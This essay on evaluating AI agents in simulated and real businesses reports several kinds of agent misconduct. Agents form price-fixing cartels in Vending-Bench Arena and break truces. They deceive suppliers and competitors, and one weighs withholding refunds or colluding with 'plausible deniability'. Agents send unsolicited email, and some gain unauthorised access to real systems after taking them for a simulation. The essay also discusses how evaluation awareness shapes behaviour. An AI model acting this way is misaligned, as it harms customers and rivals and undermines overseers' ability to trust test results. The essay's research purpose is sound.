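A week of debates later that year went worse. AI Digest describes it in *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, a summary on the project's website that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The summary carries a warning that it may contain errors, but it quotes the organisers' messages with the day and time. On day 154, an organiser called Adam recommended that the agents debate in the chat and stop preparing in Google Docs. On day 155, he reminded them of the goal and told them to assume "operator error" when something seemed broken. The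 agents then gave up debating and spent the rest of the week documenting supposed bugs, 48% of which they couldn't reproduce.

This record is useful because it includes messages that failed. If organisers reported only the successful ones, readers would conclude that agents are easy to steer. They might also give helpers too much credit for an agent's success.

Until August 2025, anyone watching could also write in the chat. Viewers helped the agents when they got stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. Once the agents were capable enough to work alone, the organisers closed the chat so that they could be confident the agents had come up with their own strategies. Outsiders can still email the agents, so an agent's idea may have come from a person.

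### When researchers should step in

The best reason to intervene is that an agent can affect people who never agreed to take part. On Christmas Day 2025, the AI Village agents had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found an email address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, and sent him a long thank-you message, which made him furious. Willison (2025) traced the email through the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* and argued that agents shouldn't contact strangers without human review.

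Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that the organisers had changed the prompt to forbid unsolicited email and had also messaged the agents. By his account, the agents were so far changing their approach completely. He added that the change should probably have come sooner, because the agents had already been emailing organisations. In one two-week period, Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, most of them containing errors. (They had also made up most of the addresses, which spared some of the recipients.)

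AI Village now requires agents to ask for approval before they contact people who haven't written to them first. Like the check on Claudius's purchases, this stops an action at the last step, so researchers can study the message an agent tried to send without a stranger receiving it. When an experiment could hurt someone, this is usually better than letting the action go ahead, or warning the agent early and not learning what it would have done. Andon Labs plans to keep a human check on high-stakes actions until it trusts its agents to resist manipulation.

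Money is a weaker reason, though researchers can't ignore it. AI Village costs about $10,000 a month, and a stuck agent costs as much as a working one. In Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 16,403 turns stuck because of bad assumptions before it earned one badge.

Waiting before helping a stuck agent can also show whether it can recover by itself. Gemini once got stuck on a road in Pokémon Blue because the test set-up couldn't press the buttons fast enough for it to walk out. It tried various escapes for four hours, then used a flying move to leave. In another game, the agent spent 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, searching a menu for a destination that wasn't there. Karten and colleagues describe how it stopped after going through the whole list, and then walked. An organiser who helped after an hour would have concluded that the agent couldn't recover by itself. Waiting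 in a video game uses only time and computing, but a shop could lose real money in those hours.

### What to write down

A usable log records when each intervention happened, who sent it, its exact wording, the reason for it, and what the agent was doing before and after it. The table compares five published accounts against that standard.

| Intervention | Time | Sender | Wording | Reason | Before | After |
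|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-orders at Anthropic | Not given | An employee | Paraphrased | Not given | Claudius responded to single requests | It announced the concierge service |
| Onion contract | Not given | An employee | Paraphrased | The contract was illegal | Both agents were ready to agree | Seymour Cash cancelled it |
| Lift Key hint in Pokémon | Not given | Zhang | Paraphrased | A bug in the game | Not given | Not given |
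| AI Village debate week | Day 155, 18:05 | Adam | Quoted in part | Agents blamed their own errors on bugs | They were reporting bugs | They reported more bugs |
| AI Village email ban | Late December 2025 | The organisers | Paraphrased | Complaints from recipients | Agents were emailing strangers | They complied at first, according to Binksmith |

The exact wording of a nudge matters because asking "can you afford this?" helps an agent less than saying "cancel these orders". The agent's behaviour before the nudge shows whether it was already changing course. With a good log, researchers can also replay the run from just before the nudge and leave the nudge out.

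Researchers should write the log during the run, because later descriptions change. During the first Pokémon run, the FAQ quoted in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* said Zhang gave no specific hints, and that the message about the key was the only thing that came close. By June, the FAQ called that message the only exception. The difference is small, but a reader with the original message could judge whether it was a hint. AI Village's record of the story project is better, because AI Digest prints the organiser's opening message with its date and sender.

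Changes made together need separate entries. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes an earlier occasion when an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help. The organisers repaired its computer and talked with it until it seemed better. Either action could have ended the trouble. If the repair did, that would suggest the cause was in the environment rather than in the agent.

The log should also include blocked orders, refused emails and periods when staff were expected to answer but didn't. Someone reading only the messages sent to the agent wouldn't recognize these as interventions. For Project Vend, the most useful missing entry is the number of purchases that humans refused and what each would have cost.

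## Check whether the agent suspected a simulation

An agent's suspicion that it is in a test can influence a run, but even a complete log of interventions doesn't record that suspicion. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents agreed with their rivals to keep prices high, and some of them also wrote that their world was a simulation. Those remarks don't establish that the agents were only playing a game and would behave better in a real shop.

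### What made a cartel attractive

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree on prices instead of competing. Agents in the Arena can email one another, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

Andon Labs says customers there almost always pick the cheapest option, so a small price cut can win most of the sales. In an invented example, three machines sell the same drink, which costs them $1 a can, and customers buy 30 cans a day at any price. If all three charge $3, each sells 10 cans and makes $20 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.90, it sells all 30 cans and makes $57, while the others make nothing. If the others respond and the price falls to $1.10, each makes $1. All three therefore gain a lot by agreeing to stay at $3, but the first to break the agreement makes even more until the others respond.

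The agents also had strong instructions to make money. A news report carried by Radio Royal describes Claude Opus 4.6 as under orders to do "whatever it takes". People disagree about what that phrase permits. An obedient agent might take it literally, which makes its misconduct hard to interpret. But employers use such phrases loosely, and a decent employee knows they don't permit crime, so the phrase could also be a good test.

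The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because some models refused to join cartels in the same games where others formed them. It may still have mattered. TechRepublic cites a separate test of AI managers, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model. A similar instruction about prices might have prevented some of the cartels.

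At least one version of the Arena prompt also told the agents that they were competing and threatened the less profitable ones with shutdown, according to notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that Anthropic published with the model). This makes an agent's rank matter as well as its balance. A cartel that enriches everyone equally leaves the ranking unchanged, so an agent trying to move up has a reason to join the agreement and then break it.

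Real managers also have sales targets and fear for their jobs, and some fix prices. But a real employer could face heavy fines for a cartel, so it has a reason to forbid one. The company behind the machines in the Arena faced no such risk.

Agents could complain to management by email, but TechRepublic reports that every complaint received the same automatic reply: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." Nobody intervened. In real markets, cartel members take a risk in trusting each other, because a competitor can report them to the authorities and, in the United States, the first member to confess can sometimes escape prosecution. An agent in the Arena that saw complaints lead to no action had much less reason to fear being reported or betrayed.

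The lack of replies from management's address can better explain why cartels lasted than why they began, because an agent that proposed a deal before anyone had complained didn't yet know that management would do nothing.

### Which models fixed prices

The table combines results from Andon Labs with the account of Opus 4.6 in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

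| Model | Setting | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Arena | Formed a cartel and raised bottled water to $3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Five Arena games | Started every cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same five games | Joined when invited |
| GPT-5.5 | The same five games | Never joined |
| Claude Opus 5 | Six Arena games | Proposed or joined cartels in all six |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | Four Arena games | None |

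The agents made these agreements deliberately. In earlier games, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, then agreed to the deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". When a competitor undercut the agreed price, Opus 4.8 warned that it and a third agent had far larger reserves and would outlast the competitor in a price war.

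Five games are too few to estimate reliably how often Fable 5 forms cartels, so Andon Labs ran 24 more simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. These runs used other, internal business simulations, so the figures do not measure how often the models form cartels in the Arena. With so few runs, some of the difference between the models could be due to chance.

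Fable 5 also sent other agents roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. This gave it more chances to propose a deal, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than double that of Opus 4.8. If both figures describe the same runs, Fable 5 sent at least about twelve times as many emails that tried to coordinate.

The number of cartels an agent forms also depends on whether other players agree to join. Opus 4.8 was willing to collude with Fable 5. If Fable 5 had played only against copies of GPT-5.5 that refused as they did in those five games, it would have formed no cartels, even if it had made just as many offers. The number of offers a model makes is therefore a better measure of its tendencies than the number of cartels it forms.

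Some of the other conduct in these stories is ordinary hard business. When a machine run by an OpenAI model ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75%, which is unfriendly but usually legal. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later, which was deceptive. Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor so that it could control what the competitor charged. Many wholesalers want customers to depend on them, but using that dependence to dictate retail prices can break competition law. Calling all of this "ruthless" obscures which conduct would be legal for a real shop and which might get it prosecuted.

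Fable 5 started every cartel in its five Arena games but finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. A cartel raises everyone's margins, so it also helps competitors that run their machines better.

### The truces that Opus 5 broke

According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with other agents across its Arena games, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up products between the machines or agreeing on minimum prices.

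Opus 5 broke eleven truces in six games, or nearly two per game, but TechRepublic's comparison doesn't include the number of truces each model made, so it can't show which model was most likely to break a truce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Opus 5 made 22 truces and Kimi made two. Each would have broken half of its truces, and Opus 5 would be as reliable a partner as Kimi.

It's also unclear how bad it is to break a truce over prices. Customers benefit when a cartel collapses, and a competition authority would welcome it. But the other agents had relied on a promise, and an owner would worry about an agent that makes agreements so lightly. Opus 5 seems to deserve criticism both for making these deals and for breaking them, though breaking them undid some of the harm to customers.

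The $11,182 that many accounts attach to this behaviour is Opus 5's average balance in Vending-Bench 2, listed as $11,181.87 on Andon Labs' leaderboard. That is the single-player test, where Opus 5 has no rivals to collude with or betray, so the figure can't show that price-fixing is profitable. TechRepublic presents it as the average balance Opus 5 reached in competition with other agents. Opus 5 also lost the Arena games in which it broke the truces, to GPT-5.6 Sol.

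### What the agents wrote about the simulation

An agent shows simulation awareness when its reasoning suggests that it thinks its world is simulated or a test. The published system prompt for Vending-Bench 2 opens by telling the agent that it is Charles Paxton, an autonomous AI agent working for Vendings and Stuff, with a machine at a real San Francisco address. The company's name alone might make a reader suspicious. The emails provide more clues, as does the clock, since a year passes in a few thousand messages.

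Researchers at Andon Labs thought Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, and they gave this as the second reason for its conduct, after the profit instruction. Futurism quotes the Cambridge AI ethicist Henry Shevlin, who said that older models were in an almost dreamy state and often didn't realise they were AIs. He said current models understand their situation quite well. Claudius, which once promised to deliver snacks while wearing a blazer, is one of the older group.

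Opus 4.8 was more explicit. It reasoned that coordinating prices by message was "allowed in this sim" and noted that agents had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. It found no rule against its plan, so it went ahead. In another case it decided not to collude with a competitor called George because this was "risky and probably against the rules".

Andon Labs treats the refusal as a sign that Opus 4.8 was wondering how the simulation might punish it. That fits Opus 4.8's other reasoning, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention a simulation, and "the rules" could also mean the law or the terms of the location. If Andon Labs is right, Opus 4.8 believed it was in a simulation both when it colluded and when it refused, and chose differently because of the penalty it expected. In that case, knowing that an agent has recognised a simulation isn't enough to predict what it will do.

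Fable 5 considered skipping a payment, apparently a refund, because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". This reasoning depends on nobody getting hurt, so it should no longer apply in a real shop with real customers. Opus 4.8's reasoning about what the game allowed could carry over more easily, because a real business also has rules that don't mention some kinds of misconduct and penalties that seem unlikely.

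Fable 5 did not always treat the simulation as an excuse. In one run, it first ruled out price-fixing deals as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later, while losing money in a price war, it considered such a deal with a competitor called Owen. It now thought that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability", and that at worst Owen would ignore the offer.

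### An agent that suspected traps

Awareness of being in a simulation can also make an agent cautious. In November 2026, the Chinese outlet 新智元 summarised Andon Labs' findings on Claude Fable 5.2, which remembered details of the Vending-Bench paper. When a supplier went out of business, the agent took it for a set-up. It treated customer complaints as exam questions and suspected that its trading partners were fake.

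These suspicions were partly correct, because Andon Labs built such problems into the simulation. The agent placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. It reportedly ranked 12th with $9,628.48, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484.21.

Suspicion does not account for the whole gap of nearly $7,000. According to 新智元, Andon Labs considers the unwillingness to take risks only one of the causes. Fable 5.2 also bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods, and had trouble remembering things. A hypothetical shop that sells a drink for $2 makes 40% less profit per can if it pays $1.40 instead of $1.00. Fable 5.2 finished 42% below the leader, so expensive stock could explain much of the difference. But suspicion may have helped make the stock expensive, because a customer who orders little has little bargaining power.

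Caution is also good business when some suppliers are dishonest. Andon Labs found that GPT-5.1, an older model, trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and then found that the company had closed. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40. A human buyer who suspected a trap would have done better in those cases, whether or not they thought the world was real. So small orders are not good evidence that an agent suspected a simulation unless it gives that suspicion as the motive in its reasoning.

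Knowledge of the benchmark should have helped Fable 5.2 with pricing. If it remembered how the simulation calculates sales, it could try a few prices and work out the most profitable one. If the linear formula given earlier has base sales of 8 units, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5, and each unit costs $1, the best price is about $2.17. That price earns a profit of $8.17 a day, compared with $8.00 at the reference price. The knowledge is worth 17 cents a day in this example, while paying $1.40 for each unit instead of $1.00 would reduce daily profit by about $3.

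An agent's awareness of a test can therefore raise its score through better pricing and lower it through needless caution. Without a comparison, nobody can say how much this awareness raised or lowered Fable 5.2's balance.

A test with real money gives some idea of how much the value of caution depends on the environment. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and run them on the open market. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Astra came first by spending little, losing an average of $89 per business and selling nothing. Fable 5.2 made 11 sales across its five businesses and lost an average of $203 on each, according to Andon Labs' figures.

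Spending cautiously reduced Fable 5.2's earnings in Vending-Bench 2, where many models make a profit, but it helped Astra where every business lost money. Fable 5.2 was bolder than Astra with real money, losing $503 on a single business. This would make sense if Fable 5.2 placed small orders in Vending-Bench because it suspected that particular test was a simulation. However, promoting a new website for three days is very different from stocking a vending machine for a year, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

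### "It knew it was a game"

Defenders of the agents argue that the price-fixing says nothing about real conduct, because the agents knew that they were in a game. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent believed that its world was simulated.
2. This belief caused the price-fixing.
3. The agent can tell a real business from a simulated one, and would behave better in the real one.

The argument works only if all three premises are true. If the first has a 70% chance of being true, and each later one has a 70% chance given that those before it are true, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. Even if the argument fails, the price-fixing may not carry over to real shops for other reasons, such as the profit instruction or the lack of replies from the management address.

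### Did the agents believe it?

The evidence is strongest for Fable 5, which referred to the simulation while considering what to do. Andon Labs also describes Opus 4.8 as often aware of the simulation. The evidence is weaker for Opus 4.6, which the researchers thought was probably aware of it.

Even a plain statement in an agent's reasoning may not show what the model believes. An agent that wants to collude can justify it by saying that nobody real will suffer, whether or not it believes that. In 2026, Anthropic had to go back on a claim about what Claude had believed in another set of tests. It concluded that it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what Claude had said.

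An agent can also suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic looks for this with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal signals instead of its words. cheema (2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. This matters because agents that recognised the simulation in Vending-Bench have responded with both misconduct and excessive care.

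An agent may also suspect a simulation without being certain. If it is 80% sure its customers are simulated and withholds their refunds for that reason, it accepts a 20% chance of cheating real people. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, which cheema quotes, Claude should act the same whether or not it suspects a test, because the consequences may be real. By that standard, Fable 5 behaved badly even if it was right that its customers were simulated.

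So the first premise is probably true of Fable 5, in the ordinary sense that it believed its world was simulated. The premise is less certain for other models, and we can't determine whether it's true from what an agent says.

### Did the belief cause the price-fixing?

The best evidence against this premise is that Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The insurer was simulated, just as the customers were, so if thinking that nobody would get hurt were enough to remove Fable 5's objections, it should have removed this one too.

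The agent's refusal to make a false insurance claim rules out the simple explanation that it thought everything was permitted in a game. The refusal is still compatible with a weaker explanation, in which the belief that it was in a simulation was necessary but not sufficient. That belief might have weakened the agent's objections enough for it to talk privately with Owen about prices, but not enough for it to make a false claim.

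Something else must therefore separate what Fable 5 would do from what it wouldn't. Andon Labs suggests that the difference could be how easily someone might detect the behaviour, though it calls this reading speculative. Quiet price coordination is harder to spot than outright fraud. The phrase "plausible deniability" supports the idea, because an agent that was sure it was alone in a game, with nobody to check its behaviour, would have no need to deny anything.

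Training is another possible explanation. Fraud is a familiar crime that is easy to recognize, and developers probably train models to refuse it more consistently than they train them to refuse a friendly email about prices. Claudius similarly refused to supply dangerous goods but gave in to requests for discounts. Fable 5 could therefore have behaved as it did without thinking about detection.

The order of events in Fable 5's reasoning also counts against the premise. Fable 5 believed it was in a simulation both when it ruled out price-fixing and when it later changed its mind, so the belief can't explain the change. Between the two decisions, a price war had started costing it money.

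Comparing models gives another reason to doubt that test awareness leads to collusion. On Anthropic's measure, test awareness shaped a choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. If awareness led to collusion, we would expect slightly more of it from Opus 5.5. Yet Andon Labs found that Opus 5 joined cartels in all of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. The percentages differ only slightly and come from Anthropic's own audits, not from Vending-Bench, but they don't support the idea that the more aware model behaves worse.

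Belief in a simulation seems a more plausible explanation for the skipped payment, because Fable 5 gave the simulation as its reason. The belief probably contributed to the price-fixing at most, and the losses from the price war and the lack of any penalty seem to have mattered more.

### Would the agent recognise a real shop?

Lying is accepted in the board game Diplomacy because all the players have agreed to be deceived. Andon Labs allowed its Arena agents to trade and cooperate, which is different from telling them that cheating is part of the game. People often compare the Arena with Diplomacy to argue that a model may deceive and cheat freely if it can tell games from reality, but the comparison also assumes that the model can do so.

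Claude World similarly says that the instructions in Anthropic's coding product and Claude's training keep such behaviour in check in normal use. That may be true of coding, where Claude rarely has competitors to fix prices with. It's less reassuring for a shop, where Claude would have the same opportunities as in the Arena.

Several incidents in 2026 count directly against the third premise. In security tests, evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected the models to the real internet. The models then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, though one model stopped once it realised its mistake.

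These models had been told something false, so their error is easier to excuse than the same error by a shop agent that had been told no such thing. They were also doing security exercises, which are very different from ordinary trade. But they made the dangerous mistake of taking the real world for a simulation, and they persisted in it despite plenty of contrary evidence. An agent trying to finish its task has a motive to make this mistake, because its actions would harm no one in a simulation.

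A real shop might give an agent equally good reasons to suspect a test. Emails from a real wholesaler look much like those a language model writes. A business run by Andon Labs would carry the name of a company known for simulated shops, which newer models have learned about from published accounts. In a simulation, Fable 5.2 correctly suspected that its trading partners weren't real. If it wrongly suspected the same at Andon Market, it might use that to justify not paying a real customer a refund.

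Real-money tests have not yet settled the matter. *Make Me a Million-Bench* used real bank accounts, but its rules banned unsolicited contact and required easy refunds, which removed some of the main temptations that agents had given in to in the Arena. Good behaviour there would show that an agent can follow clear rules about refunds, but not whether it would fix prices if a competitor wrote to it.

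The third premise is the weakest. Models can sometimes tell they are in a simulation, as Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 did, but this does not mean they reliably recognise reality. An agent that assumed every shop was simulated would have been right throughout Vending-Bench, even though it would also mistake every real business for a simulation.

### Good behaviour can also be a response to the test

If we excuse an agent's misconduct because it suspected a simulation, we should also doubt its good conduct for the same reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have meant its ethical reasons for turning down collusion, or it may have recognised a test of its honesty and given the answer that usually scores well. Both explanations are also possible for Opus 5.5's thirty or so refusals.

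The refusals still show that Opus 5.5 can recognise a cartel and refuse to join it. They are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a vaguer offer. A real competitor might only remark that both shops are losing money on Coke, and leave the agent to infer that they should raise prices together. That looks less like a test, so an agent that behaves well mainly when it notices a test would be more likely to accept.

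## Test the explanation by changing one part of the world

We don't know whether Claude Opus 4.6 would have lied to a supplier that kept proper records, or whether Fable 5 would have fixed prices in a market with a regulator, because no published experiment has run the same agent with and without these conditions. Researchers can test this by changing one part of the environment and leaving everything else alone. Backlund and Petersson did so on a small scale when they varied the daily fee and the starting balance.

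### The procedure

1. State the claim as something to count, such as the share of price negotiations in which the agent makes a false statement.
2. Name the one feature of the environment that might explain the behaviour.
3. Write down what each explanation predicts before running anything.
4. Change that feature alone, and keep the same model and scaffold.
5. Run both versions many times, and fix the number of runs in advance.
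6. Compare the rates, counting every run.

The third step guards against hindsight, because almost any result can look like support for a theory that nobody wrote down.

Keeping the agent the same means also keeping settings that look minor the same. Andon Labs got much better results from Opus 4.8 just by lowering its reasoning setting. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions substantially changed how far above competitive levels language models set their prices. A researcher who adds a line to the prompt to explain a new supplier has therefore changed the agent's instructions as well as the supplier.

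### A supplier that checks its records

Suppose agents lie to suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 because lying is profitable. The suspected feature of the environment is that suppliers believe what agents write to them.

The replacement supplier needs a ledger and a checker. Ordinary code records every order, payment and email between the agent and that supplier. When the agent describes their past dealings, the checker compares the description with the ledger and gives the result to the language model that writes the reply. If the agent claims to order 500 units a month and the ledger shows 120, the supplier quotes the real figure and refuses the discount. The supplier's costs, lowest price and tone don't change, and an honest request gets the same answer as before.

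The supplier should check only what a real wholesaler could, so it can at most ask for a copy of a rival quote. A supplier that knew every competitor's prices might stop the lying, but we would learn little about real trade.

The explanations make different predictions about what happens after a supplier first catches the agent in a lie:

| Explanation | Lies about past orders | Lies about rival quotes |
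|---|---|---|
| The agent lies when lying pays | Fall | Fall if suppliers start asking for proof |
| The agent lies when it expects to get away with it | Fall | Continue or increase |
| The agent lies out of habit | Continue | Continue |

Until that first catch, the agent has no sign that anything is different, so the rates should match in both worlds. If they differ by more than chance can explain, the researchers have probably changed something else by accident, such as how friendly the supplier sounds.

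Suppose the gullible supplier is replaced with one that checks the agent's claims, so that lying no longer helps. If the agent keeps lying, the first supplier's gullibility was not what sustained the behaviour, and more of it should be attributed to the model. If the agent stops, the lying depended on the environment. It would be an artifact of the test only if real suppliers check claims about as carefully as the new supplier does.

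A cheaper test should come first, because nobody has shown that the lies earn anything with the existing supplier. Researchers can take a negotiating email from an old run, make a copy without the false claim, and send that supplier each version 50 times. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tests agents with similar pairs that differ only in the last thing the agent sees. If both emails get the same discount, the lie doesn't help, although the agent may still expect it to.

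The new supplier also needs its own test. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes simulated users that researchers had deliberately altered, including one that gave kinder feedback to a chosen agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three sets of quality checks missed it. Sending the supplier identical emails under each agent's name would catch a simple version of this favouritism.

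### A run that starts again from the middle

Researchers can save a simulation's state, which consists of the agent's message history and notes, the bank balance, the stock, the orders in transit and each supplier's memory. They can then start repeated runs from that state and add a nudge to some of them.

The run in which the agent contacted the FBI would be a good one to test this way. Researchers could go back to the moment before the first automatic message and try three versions of it. The first would be the original, and the second would add that the business is still open and the fee is still due. The third would include something irrelevant, such as the weather, because any new text might be enough to break a loop. For each version, they would record whether the agent sold anything in the next 200 messages.

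If only the second message restarts the business, the agent was stuck because it lacked the information in that message. If the weather report works equally well, the repetition probably kept it stuck. If no message works, the agent's false belief was probably too firm for a single message to change.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) uses a similar method on a smaller scale. After one fixed action, the agent receives a report of failure, a report of success or no report. The experiment runs in a custom simulated office because the standard agent benchmarks are designed to score agents and don't let researchers swap in a different response.

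*E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of people's everyday lives, used restarts to test the simulator itself. It continued from one saved state on day 60 for 14 days, first with the full system and then with each of three components removed in turn. One component picks at random among several ways an action might turn out. Without it, the share of actions that did not go as stated fell from 49% to 19%, which suggests that a language model deciding outcomes on its own lets too many plans succeed. Each version was run only once, though each run covered ten simulated people.

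Many continuations from one saved state provide little evidence about how the agent would act at other moments. A sound version of the test would use saved states from several runs and compare the messages within each state.

Researchers can also give the agent a hint at the start. In *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol directed two paid workers in Cairo by chat, with a budget for building as many USB desk lamps as possible. They built two in five shifts. Ahmed and Khalil then rebuilt the first two shifts as a simulation and ran five variants of it, with and without a one-page note from an imaginary previous manager about where to buy parts and who could wire them.

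The note raised Sol's average from 1.0 lamps to 9.2. It raised Claude Opus 5.5's average, over three runs per variant, only from 2.2 to 4.6. Ahmed and Khalil had based the note on Sol's mistakes, so it helped Sol much more than Opus 5.5. Similarly, a tip from an Anthropic employee may not have helped another model as much as it helped Claudius.

### Shops that nobody can restart

A real shop can't be restored to a saved state, but a company with several shops can introduce a change at each one on a different date. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. The seven office machines that Andon Labs ran would have been enough for a small one.

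Suppose the company wants to know whether showing an agent what each item cost will stop it from selling at a loss. Anthropic made that change in phase two together with many others, so its effect can't be separated from theirs. In a staggered trial, one office would get the cost display in week 3, another in week 5, and so on until week 15, with the order of the offices chosen at random. The company could then compare offices that have the display with those still waiting for it.

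In an invented example, the first office makes 20 sales below cost in the week before the change and 8 in the week after. Over the same two weeks, the average in the six waiting offices falls from 20 to 15. Something all seven offices share, such as bored customers, probably accounts for 5 of the first office's 12 fewer sales, and the cost display for the other 7.

Because the order is random, researchers can also test the effect for significance. Seven offices can take their turns in 5,040 orders, and researchers can calculate how large the effect would have looked under each. If the real order gives a larger effect than nearly all the others, chance is a poor explanation. Three offices have only six possible orders, so even if the real order gives the largest effect, that could happen by chance one time in six.

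The company would have to keep the model and the rest of the scaffold unchanged for about four months, which is a lot to ask when a better model may come out in that time. News of a trick could also spread from one office to another. The result would apply only to offices like those.

### Nine cartels against four

Andon Labs found cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. These counts compare two models, but the arithmetic would be the same for one model tested in two environments.

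Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. Cartels formed in 13 of the 24 runs. If the model made no difference, any 13 runs could have been the ones with cartels, and there are 2,496,144 ways to choose them. The table shows how many of those ways give Fable 5 nine or more cartels.

| Fable 5's cartels | Opus 4.8's cartels | Number of ways |
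|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 220 × 495 = 108,900 |
| 10 | 3 | 66 × 220 = 14,520 |
| 11 | 2 | 12 × 66 = 792 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 × 12 = 12 |

These add up to 124,224, or 4.98% of the total. An equally uneven split in Opus 4.8's direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. One more cartel among Fable 5's runs would have lowered the p-value to 0.036, so the result is better treated as modest evidence of a difference than as a failed test.

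How many runs would have been enough? Suppose the true rates are 75% and 33.3% (p₁ and p₂), with an average of 54.2% (p̄). We want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold. A standard formula for the number of runs per condition is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The first term is 1.96 × √0.4965 = 1.381, and the second is 0.84 × √0.4097 = 0.538. The square of their sum is 3.68. Dividing by 0.417², or 0.174, gives 21.2, so each condition needs 22 runs. Fisher's test is slightly stricter than the test this formula is based on, and a common correction raises the number to 26 runs per condition.

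By the same formula, 12 runs per model had only about a 54% chance of detecting a difference this large. Smaller differences need far more runs. Detecting a difference between 60% and 40% would take 97 per condition. The runs are also expensive. Andon Labs says a model averages 60 to 100 million output tokens per run of Vending-Bench 2, so 44 runs of that length would produce between 2.6 and 4.4 billion tokens.

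### What the ± means

In September 2026, Andon Labs listed Opus 5 at $11,182 ± 2,094 and Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± 1,181, with five runs each. Neither Andon Labs nor Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, defines the ±. It may be one standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically fall from the average, since Backlund and Petersson used that for the error bands in the first Vending-Bench paper. It could also be a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average itself and, with five runs, equals the standard deviation divided by √5.

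If the figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the two models is √((2,094² + 1,181²) ÷ 5), or about $1,075. The difference is $245, less than a quarter of that. The 95% interval runs from Opus 5 scoring about $2,400 lower to about $2,800 higher. If the figures are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is about $2,404, and the $245 difference is even weaker evidence. Either way, the scores are not evidence that Opus 5 is better at running the shop. Detecting a true difference of $245 would take roughly 755 runs per model.

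The missing definition of the ± matters more at the top of the list. GPT-6 Astra, at $15,515 ± 1,074, leads Opus 5 by $4,333. If the ± is a standard deviation, the gap is 4.1 standard errors, which would be strong evidence of a real lead. If the ± is a standard error, the gap is only 1.8 standard errors and could be luck.

### Two experiments that changed one feature

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested the kind of pressure agents face in Vending-Bench Arena. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers could message one another.

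Some sellers' instructions included a warning that a regulator was monitoring their messages and would revoke their licences for collusion. Others included a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission them if they did not keep healthy profit margins.

| Added to the sellers' instructions | Average trade price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 |
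| Regulator's warning | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 |
| Chief executive's threat | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 |
| Both | $96.16 | $95.65 to $96.55 |

The warning lowered prices when it came alone but had almost no effect alongside the threat. At least one version of the Arena prompt included a similar threat, so adding a regulator to the Arena might not end the cartels. However, besides adding pressure, the chief executive's message told the sellers that stock was limited and that buyers needed the metal, which is a reason to charge more even without colluding. Agrawal and colleagues also had a language model score the sellers' private reasoning, and the scores showed more coordination under the threat, so scarcity is probably not the whole explanation.

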